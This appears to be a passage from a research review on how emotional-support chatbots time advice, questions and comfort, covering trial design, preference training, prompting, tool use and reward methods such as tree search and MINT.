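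A trial with four groups could separate the effect of when advice is given from the effect of what the model knows when it writes the advice. Everyone would first describe a current problem on a detailed form, including what they had tried and what stood in the way. For half of the participants, a model would use the form to write the advice before the chat began. For the other half, the model would know only what the person told it in the chat. Within each half, researchers would randomly assign participants to receive the advice either in the first reply or after several turns of comfort and questions.

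| | Advice in the first reply | Advice after comfort and questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model has read the form | Well-informed advice, early | The same advice, late |
| Model knows only the chat | Advice based on the opening message | Advice based on the answers |

All four groups would use the same model, with the same number of turns and similar amounts of comfort, questions and advice. In the early groups, the comfort and questions would follow the advice. Human coders who didn't know the purpose of the trial would check that the model had kept to the assigned order. Filling in the form might itself help people think through their problem, but it would do so equally in every group.

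Participants would rate their distress before the chat, right after it, and two and six weeks later. They would also report whether they felt understood, whether they followed the advice and whether it helped. The later measurements matter because early impressions can mislead. *Testing Advice Response Theory in Interactions With Friends* (2016), which had 244 people discuss a real problem with a friend, points to the need to study how judgements of advice change over time.

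Ratings can also differ from behaviour. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 people three versions of an exercise coach over six weeks. Participants often rated the version without empathy as more engaging and useful, but their daily steps increased more with the more empathic versions. With so few people, this is weak evidence. All three versions also followed the order of motivational interviewing in their first session, from engaging to planning, so the study can't show whether order matters.

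The analysis would have to count everyone in their randomly assigned group, even those who left before the advice came. Otherwise, late advice would look better than it is, because only the more patient people would have stayed to judge it. Researchers should also record who asked for advice at the start, since early advice may suit those people and annoy the others. Anyone who mentioned suicidal thoughts would get help at once, regardless of the order they were assigned.

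Such a trial would need more people than most of these studies had. It would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between early and late advice. Showing that the effect of order differs by that much between the two rows of the table would take about 2,000, plus extra to replace those who don't answer the later surveys.

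Other experiments suggest that the method is practical. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days about topics the researchers assigned. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* compared two versions of the therapy chatbot Woebot to isolate one feature, the use of generative AI. Researchers could isolate the timing of advice in the same way.

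If late advice worked better only when the model hadn't read the form, asking first would help because of the information it gathers, and a model that already had the whole story could advise at once. If late advice worked better even when its wording was the same, people would need to be comforted or heard before they could use good advice, and a long first message wouldn't remove that need. If early and late advice did equally well in both halves, with groups large enough to rule out a meaningful difference, critics would have little reason to fault a model for its order alone.

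## What sets a model's order, and can it be changed?

The order in which a model uses strategies depends partly on the model and partly on its situation. GPT 5.6 Terra asked far fewer questions when it led a session than when it continued a human therapist's, so its rate of questions isn't fixed. But when Star and colleagues gave two small models the same posts and instructions, Llama-3.1-8B expressed sympathy in 3.1% of its turns and OLMo-3-7B in 39.9%, a gap that must come from the models. The two gave advice at almost the same rate, 58.9% and 57.6%.

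### Training on the next reply

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text and then to produce replies that people prefer. For the second step, people compare replies to the same message, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the language model so that its replies score well with the reward model.

According to the preference-training hypothesis, preference training rewards a helpful next reply at the expense of a good conversation. Suppose a rater has to choose between two replies to the woman who lost her job: a question about her days and a five-step plan. The plan looks more helpful. The question helps only when she reveals that her husband doesn't know about the job loss, and the rater never sees her answer. A model trained on thousands of such choices would learn to offer plans early.

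Chiu and colleagues propose preference training as a likely reason for the advice they found, and note that the raters usually have no expertise in therapy, which aims at change over many sessions. But they didn't compare any model before and after preference training, so this explanation is a conjecture. Baldo and colleagues suggest the same training as a possible cause of the opposite habit, asking too many questions. An explanation that covers both habits has to specify which preferences produce each one, and neither paper specifies them.

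The closest thing to a test comes from Zhan and colleagues, who trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, with a reward model built from more than 36,000 preference pairs. The reward model scored one reply at a time, so the hypothesis in its simplest form predicts more advice. Instead, the smaller model's score for unsolicited advice fell from 1.99 to 1.54 on a scale from 1 to 5, and its score for encouraging the person to say more rose from 1.55 to 4.56. The larger model changed in the same way. (Another language model did the scoring.)

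Rewarding single replies therefore doesn't necessarily lead to early advice. The preference pairs came from counselling dialogues and followed professional theory, so the reward model had presumably learned to score questions highly. This leaves a narrower hypothesis, that models advise too soon because ordinary raters like advice. To test it, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on ordinary raters' choices and another on counsellors' choices, then compare when each first makes a suggestion.

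The same training, which rewards good replies, raised stickiness from 0.51 to 0.65 in the smaller model and from 0.57 to 0.67 in the larger one. The increase seems to reflect fuller replies rather than a stronger habit of repeating tactics. Replies became much longer, and the number of tactics in each rose from about four and a half to about six and a half out of ten. Choosing that many tactics at random would give a stickiness of about 0.65.

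### Distress and the kind of support

A model also adjusts its support to what the seeker writes. Star and colleagues showed their two models Reddit posts piece by piece and examined whether the support changed with the model's estimate of the writer's distress. They measured that estimate with linear probes, because asking the model would have added the question and its answer to the conversation.

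The researchers had another model label partial conversations as showing no distress, mild distress, or moderate distress or worse. They then trained the probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict these labels from the lists of numbers that Llama and OLMo use to represent the text they have read. The best probes reached a macro-F1 of about 0.76 for Llama and 0.70 for OLMo. The probes' estimates did not affect the replies. The table shows how the use of each strategy changed from the lowest to the highest level of estimated distress.

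| Strategy | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching (facts, explanations or skills) | −27 points | −7 points |
| Advice | No significant change | −12 points |
| Validation | +31 points | No significant change |
| Empathy | +25 points | +11 points |
| Sympathy | No significant change | +16 points |
| Referral to other help | +9 points | +6 points |

Llama gave advice about equally often at every level of estimated distress, but it taught in 35.8% of its turns when distress was lowest and in 8.3% when it was highest. Counsellors would hold back suggestions most when a person is very upset, and OLMo did so to some extent.

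The fall in teaching is probably smaller than Llama's figures suggest. The probes nearly always found some distress, even in posts that people had rated as showing none, so the 35.8% comes from a small group of turns. Each reply could also have at most three labels, so a reply labelled as validation, empathy and advice could not be labelled as teaching too, even if it explained something. People who write calmly may also ask factual questions more often, and those call for teaching whatever the writer's mood.

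Star and colleagues consider the fall their most robust finding because it appeared in both models. But when they accounted for the similarity between turns from the same conversation, it remained significant only in Llama. The probes show that information about distress is present in the model, but not that the model uses it to choose a strategy.

The topic also affected how often models gave advice. Llama gave advice in 66.4% of turns on posts from a forum for fathers, and in 49.8% on posts from a forum for women. The fathers often wrote about practical problems such as daycare or custody. The forums still differed after the researchers accounted for estimated distress and the position of the turn, so a concrete problem seems to prompt a model to give advice at any stage of the conversation.

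A model can also follow the latest message so closely that it loses track of an earlier concern. In one conversation, a father wrote that he had slapped his children. Llama called this physical abuse and said it was never okay. He then wrote that he had mostly kept his temper under control, and Llama praised his courage and self-control. It still gave advice and pointed him to other help, but a counsellor would probably have spent longer on the children's safety.

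The instructions in this study already favoured comfort. Both models were told to listen actively, validate feelings, offer gentle encouragement and keep replies concise. The instructions didn't mention asking questions or waiting before giving advice. They may therefore partly explain the high rates of validation, but they can't explain why more than half of the turns contained advice.

### Telling a model to ask more and advise less

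The easiest way to change how a model behaves is to add a sentence to its instructions. In a 2024 study, Chiu and colleagues told models to focus more on questions that let clients express their experiences, less on possible solutions, and less on validation, sympathy and reassurance. The table shows how often each model used these three behaviours before and after the change.

| Model | Questions about experiences | Problem-solving | Normalizing |
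|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29.9% → 57.0% | 47.6% → 26.5% | 21.9% → 10.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4% → 43.9% | 40.1% → 39.2% | 21.9% → 20.5% |
| Llama 2-70B | 48.0% → 46.5% | 34.3% → 20.2% | 9.6% → 4.5% |
| Llama 2-13B | 40.1% → 32.3% | 28.0% → 12.4% | 13.7% → 4.7% |

Only GPT-4 changed substantially in all three intended directions. GPT-3.5 asked more questions but hardly reduced anything, while the two Llama models reduced what they were told to reduce but didn't ask more. (GPT-4's starting rate for normalizing is probably a slip. Elsewhere, the paper puts GPT-4 24.9 points above the average counsellor, which is impossible for a model with a rate of 21.9%.)

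GPT-4 also changed by the wrong amounts. The average counsellor asked about experiences in roughly 44% of turns. Good counsellors asked only 9.9 points more often than poor ones, so their rate can't have been above 54%, but GPT-4's was 57.0%. It still offered problem-solving more often than even poor counsellors, whose rate was about 20%. An instruction to ask more can make a model that asks too little ask too much, while it still advises too often.

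The experiment measured the frequency of advice, not its order. If GPT-4 had spread its advice evenly, cutting it from 47.6% to 26.5% of turns would have moved the first advice from about turn 2 to about turn 4. The seeker would have had more time to explain her situation, even though the model hadn't learned when to advise. The study doesn't report whether the first advice came later.

Zhan and colleagues gave the Qwen3 models definitions of the ten tactics and told them to use a variety. This lowered stickiness from 0.51 to 0.45 in the smaller model and from 0.57 to 0.52 in the larger one. When they also listed the tactics used in each previous turn and told the models to prefer unused ones, stickiness fell to 0.40 in both, which shows that even very small models can vary their tactics when given a record of earlier ones.

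### Choosing a strategy before replying

Baldo and colleagues went further and made the model commit to a strategy before it wrote anything. They turned each of their ten moves into a tool, a function that a model can call while it works on a reply. In every turn, the model had to call at least one tool, such as those for reflecting or teaching a skill. The tool returned a response that the team's psychologists had helped design, and the model then replied to the client.

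The effect depended greatly on who led the session. The table shows the average rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra.

| Move | Human therapists | Human-anchored, without → with tools | Model-led, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 27.4% | 64.4% → 44.1% | 46.0% → 43.2% |
| Reflection and validation | 56.6% | 18.2% → 36.4% | 44.8% → 49.4% |
| Teaching or practising a skill | 8.3% | 7.6% → 7.9% | 0.3% → 1.9% |
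| Explaining how something works | 5.4% | 0.8% → 1.1% | 2.3% → 4.0% |

In the human-anchored test, the tools doubled the rate of reflection and removed more than half of the excess questions. In model-led sessions, which are closer to how people use chatbots, questions fell by less than three percentage points. Based on the published averages for all ten moves, the mean gap from the therapists fell from 8.7 to 4.6 percentage points in the human-anchored test, but only from 6.0 to 5.0 in model-led sessions. Skill practice became about six times as common in those sessions but was still rare.

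The tools worked better for some of the three models than for others. By the researchers' own measure, GPT 5.6 Terra's average gap from the therapists shrank from 9.26 to 2.18 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's shrank only from 9.49 to 7.53.

Putting the same descriptions of the moves in the instructions narrowed the gap only slightly. Across the three models, the gap averaged 7.83 points without any list, 7.28 with the list in the instructions and 4.18 with the tools. One reason may be that a list describes what a model could do without requiring it to choose. Chiu and colleagues' instructions, by contrast, specified which behaviour to change and in which direction. The tools also gave the model guidance immediately before each reply, whereas the list stayed at the start of the conversation as it grew longer. The study can't separate the effect of choosing a move from the effect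 of receiving guidance just before replying.

The tools brought the models somewhat closer to the therapist's choice at particular moments. With four replies per point, the rate at which the models matched a move that most of the psychologists had identified rose from 55% to 63%. This match rate is better evidence about timing than the overall rates, because a model could match every overall rate and still use each move at the wrong moment.

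### Learning from simulated conversations

Training can change a model's habits without adding steps to each reply. The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate good example conversations. These examples show what a supporter did, but not why another strategy would have been worse at that point. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, used tree search to create the missing comparisons between strategies.

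The search begins with the seeker's first message. For the woman who lost her job, one model would score eight strategies for how well they suit what she wrote. Another would write a reply using the best-scoring strategy, and a third would answer as the woman. The simulated conversation would continue for a few turns, and a judge model would score the supporter's replies for empathy, information, human likeness and strategy. The average score becomes the value of the strategy used in the first simulated reply. The search repeats this process with other strategies and at later points in the conversation, producing a tree of possible conversations.

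To decide which branch to explore next, the search picks the one with the highest total of

value + c × prior × √(visits to the parent) / (visits to the branch + 1).

The prior is an initial estimate of how promising the branch is, and c sets how much the search explores. If the search has visited the parent 16 times, the square root of that count is 4. An untried branch gets a bonus of 4 × c × prior, and a branch with seven visits gets only 0.5 × c × prior. The search can therefore still try a strategy that seemed unpromising at first.

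Zhao and colleagues kept complete conversations in which every supporter turn had a high value, and paired those turns with low-valued alternatives at the same points. They started with 100 conversations and ended with 423. The model then learned from the pairs through direct preference optimization, which minimizes

−log σ(β log r_w − β log r_l).

r_w is the preferred reply's current probability divided by its probability when training began, r_l is the same ratio for the rejected reply, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and the preferred reply becomes twice as likely while the rejected one becomes half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22. The model lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two replies, which imitation alone doesn't teach it to do.

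On Llama-3.1-8B, the macro-F1 for choosing the reference strategy was 29.8% before training, 31.3% after the lighter form of ordinary fine-tuning and 34.5% after the new method, preference training. Preference bias, as Kang and colleagues measure it, was 1.18 before training, 2.65 after fine-tuning and 1.11 after preference training. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model rely too heavily on one strategy, and preference training seems to have corrected this.

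The 2.65 is misleading, however. It is the maximum possible score, because eight strengths that average 1 can't have a standard deviation above √7. The fine-tuned model reached it because one strategy held all the strength. This happens if the model chooses that strategy at least once when the human supporter chose another, and never chooses another when the supporter chose that one, even if the model doesn't use it especially often. The fine-tuned model still used several strategies, since its macro-F1 was 31.3% and a model that always used one strategy would score at most 12.5%. The same fine-tuning changed the bias little in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

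The new method improved strategy choice in all three models, but only slightly. Human evaluators saw a clearer difference, finding its replies more satisfying than the fine-tuned model's by 62.3% to 19.3%. They didn't compare its replies with the untrained model's, so the result doesn't show how much the training improved on the original. The preferred replies in the training data were also about a quarter longer than the rejected ones, so a liking for longer replies could account for part of the result.

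The method is nevertheless evidence against the strongest form of the preference-training hypothesis. It is a kind of preference training, but its preferences depend partly on the following turns, so a question that leads to better support later can rank above a suggestion that looks more helpful immediately.

### Giving early choices credit for later results

In *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen this link between early choices and later results. A conversation may go well because of a question asked six turns earlier, but a single score at the end doesn't show that. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

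Their method also builds a tree of simulated conversations, then treats value as a flow that divides at each branch. In the ideal solution, the probability of choosing strategy a at point s is

π(a | s) = total reward of the endings reachable through a / total reward of all endings reachable from s.

Suppose that asking the woman a question can lead to two endings, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, and making a suggestion leads to one ending, with a reward of 0.5. The rewards total 2.0, so the model should ask the question with a probability of 1.5/2.0, or 75%. This probability takes into account endings that may come many turns later. But the formula also favours branches with many endings, so two mediocre endings with rewards of 0.5 each would outweigh a single excellent one with a reward of 0.9.

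The trained model only approximates this solution. For any two points in a conversation, training penalizes a mismatch between the change in estimated value and the probabilities of the strategies chosen between them. A conversation with ten recorded points has 45 such pairs, some of them far apart, so a late change in value can directly affect how the model treats an early choice. In use, the model also simulates a few continuations before it chooses its next strategy.

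When Zou and colleagues removed the flow rule, the F1 score for choosing strategies fell from 63.6% to 55.1%. Removing the tree search lowered it to 53.5%, and removing feedback on intermediate steps lowered it to 47.5%. The flow rule helps, but the feedback matters more. Human experts preferred the model's replies in 48.5% of comparisons with GPT-4o, preferred GPT-4o's in 16.3%, and called the rest ties.

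This method estimates results at most three turns ahead, though. A judge model scores the quality of the supporter's replies, not changes in the seeker's distress, and strategy counts twice as much as empathy in that score. An early question therefore gets credit if the replies soon after it score well, whether or not the woman would feel better the next day.

The scores for choosing strategies are also much higher than in earlier tests. GPT-4o was 58.4% accurate here, whereas GPT-4 matched the human supporter in 22.1% of Kang and colleagues' items. Zou and colleagues tested the models on expanded versions of their conversations, which probably contain model-written turns. The scores may be higher because a model's choices are easier for another model to predict than a person's.

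### Rewarding a change of strategy

Zhan and colleagues aimed at repetition directly. Their method, called MINT, rewards a reply for its quality and for using different tactics from the supporter's previous turn. The second part of the reward is

novelty = Σ q(k) log[q(k)/p(k)],

where q(k) is the share of tactic k in the new reply, p(k) is its share in the previous turn, and the sum runs over all ten tactics. The researchers add 0.1 to every count so that no share is zero, and they cap the result at 5.

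Suppose the previous turn contained one sentence of validation and one of advice. Another reply with the same mix scores 0 for novelty. A reply with one sentence of validation and one question scores 0.80, and one with a paraphrase and a question scores 1.60. At each point in a conversation, the model writes eight candidate replies. Training rescales quality and novelty to run from 0 to 1 across the eight, adds them, and makes the replies with higher totals more likely. The table compares the results for Qwen3-4B with the alternatives. The first two score columns run from 1 to 5.

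| Method | Unsolicited advice | Overall empathy | Tactics per reply | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to be empathic | 2.01 | 3.75 | 4.65 | 0.57 |
| Instruction listing past tactics | 1.69 | 3.78 | 4.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for quality only | 1.73 | 4.62 | 6.58 | 0.67 |
| Reward for quality and novelty (MINT) | 1.11 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0.42 |
| Reward for quality and many tactics per reply | 2.70 | 3.49 | 8.83 | 0.86 |

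In the larger model, MINT lowered stickiness by 26.3%, from 0.57 to 0.42, while the number of tactics per reply hardly changed. Choosing 4.67 tactics out of ten at random would give a stickiness of about 0.47, so the model repeated tactics less than it would have by chance. In the smaller model, stickiness stayed at 0.51. MINT scored higher on empathy than the instruction that listed past tactics, but the instruction produced slightly less repetition. This contradicts Zhan and colleagues' claim that MINT beat every alternative on both measures.

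The last row shows how a poorly chosen reward for variety can backfire. That version was rewarded for using many tactics within one reply, so it used almost all of them every time. As a result, every reply had nearly the same mix, and the model talked about itself far more than before.

The fall in unsolicited advice may be due as much to the training conversations as to a general ability to vary tactics. The conversations came from older chatbots, which gave advice in most of their turns, so a reply that differed from the previous turn would often be one without advice. The model could have earned much of its reward by learning to ask questions instead of giving advice, regardless of the previous turn.

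### Why variety is not good timing

MINT's novelty score doesn't depend on the stage of the conversation. If one turn contains only a question and the next only a suggestion, the second turn scores the same as it would if the order were reversed. A model could also alternate between questions and suggestions forever and score high each time, because the formula compares each turn only with the previous one. The quality reward may discourage badly timed replies, but the novelty score doesn't favor exploring first.

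Good support sometimes requires repetition, as Jiang and colleagues' skilled listeners showed. If the woman who lost her job starts to rehearse what she will tell her husband, the supporter should stay with the rehearsal for several turns, even though each turn would earn little or no reward for novelty. A model trained to avoid repeating its last strategy might abandon the exercise just as it became useful.

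MINT's own results suggest a similar problem. The larger model averaged 4.86 out of 5 for encouraging people to say more, so nearly every reply must have invited the person to continue. This is good practice early on, but it may get in the way near the end, when someone has told the whole story and asks what to do. The average doesn't show whether the model treated these stages differently.

Each of the model's replies in the test also followed the human supporter's real earlier messages, never the model's own, so its replies couldn't shape the conversation. Zhan and colleagues chose this design because a recorded seeker can't respond to a new message, and because asking distressed people to try the model would raise ethical concerns. As a result, they can't say whether the variety would last through a conversation the model led.

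### Textbook order in synthetic conversations

In tree search, the preferences of the model that scores possible strategies can determine in advance which order the trained model learns. Zhao and colleagues told the scoring model to act as a psychologist with expertise in emotional support. Such a model was presumably trained on text saying that supporters should explore, then comfort, then advise. If it scores strategies accordingly, the search will keep conversations in that order and the trained model will learn it. The trained model will then do well in a later test on similar conversations, whether or not the order helps anyone.

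Zou and colleagues report that their model's mix of strategies moves from exploration to action much as in the reference conversations, and they call its diversity expert-level. But the supporters in ESConv, one of the two reference collections, had just learned that order in a tutorial, and the other collection, ExTES, consists of conversations written by language models. Matching these references shows that the model has learned a familiar script, which may not suit a particular seeker. The same risk applies to SocialSim (2025), one of the systems in their comparison, because it also relies on simulated support conversations.

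Researchers could test whether a model follows a fixed script by varying the simulated seekers. Some would open with a complete account and ask which benefit form they need. Others would write one vague sentence and hold back a fact that makes the obvious advice useless, such as that their husband doesn't know about the problem. A model with good timing would answer the first group at once and ask the second group questions, while a model that had only learned the textbook order would take both groups through the same stages.
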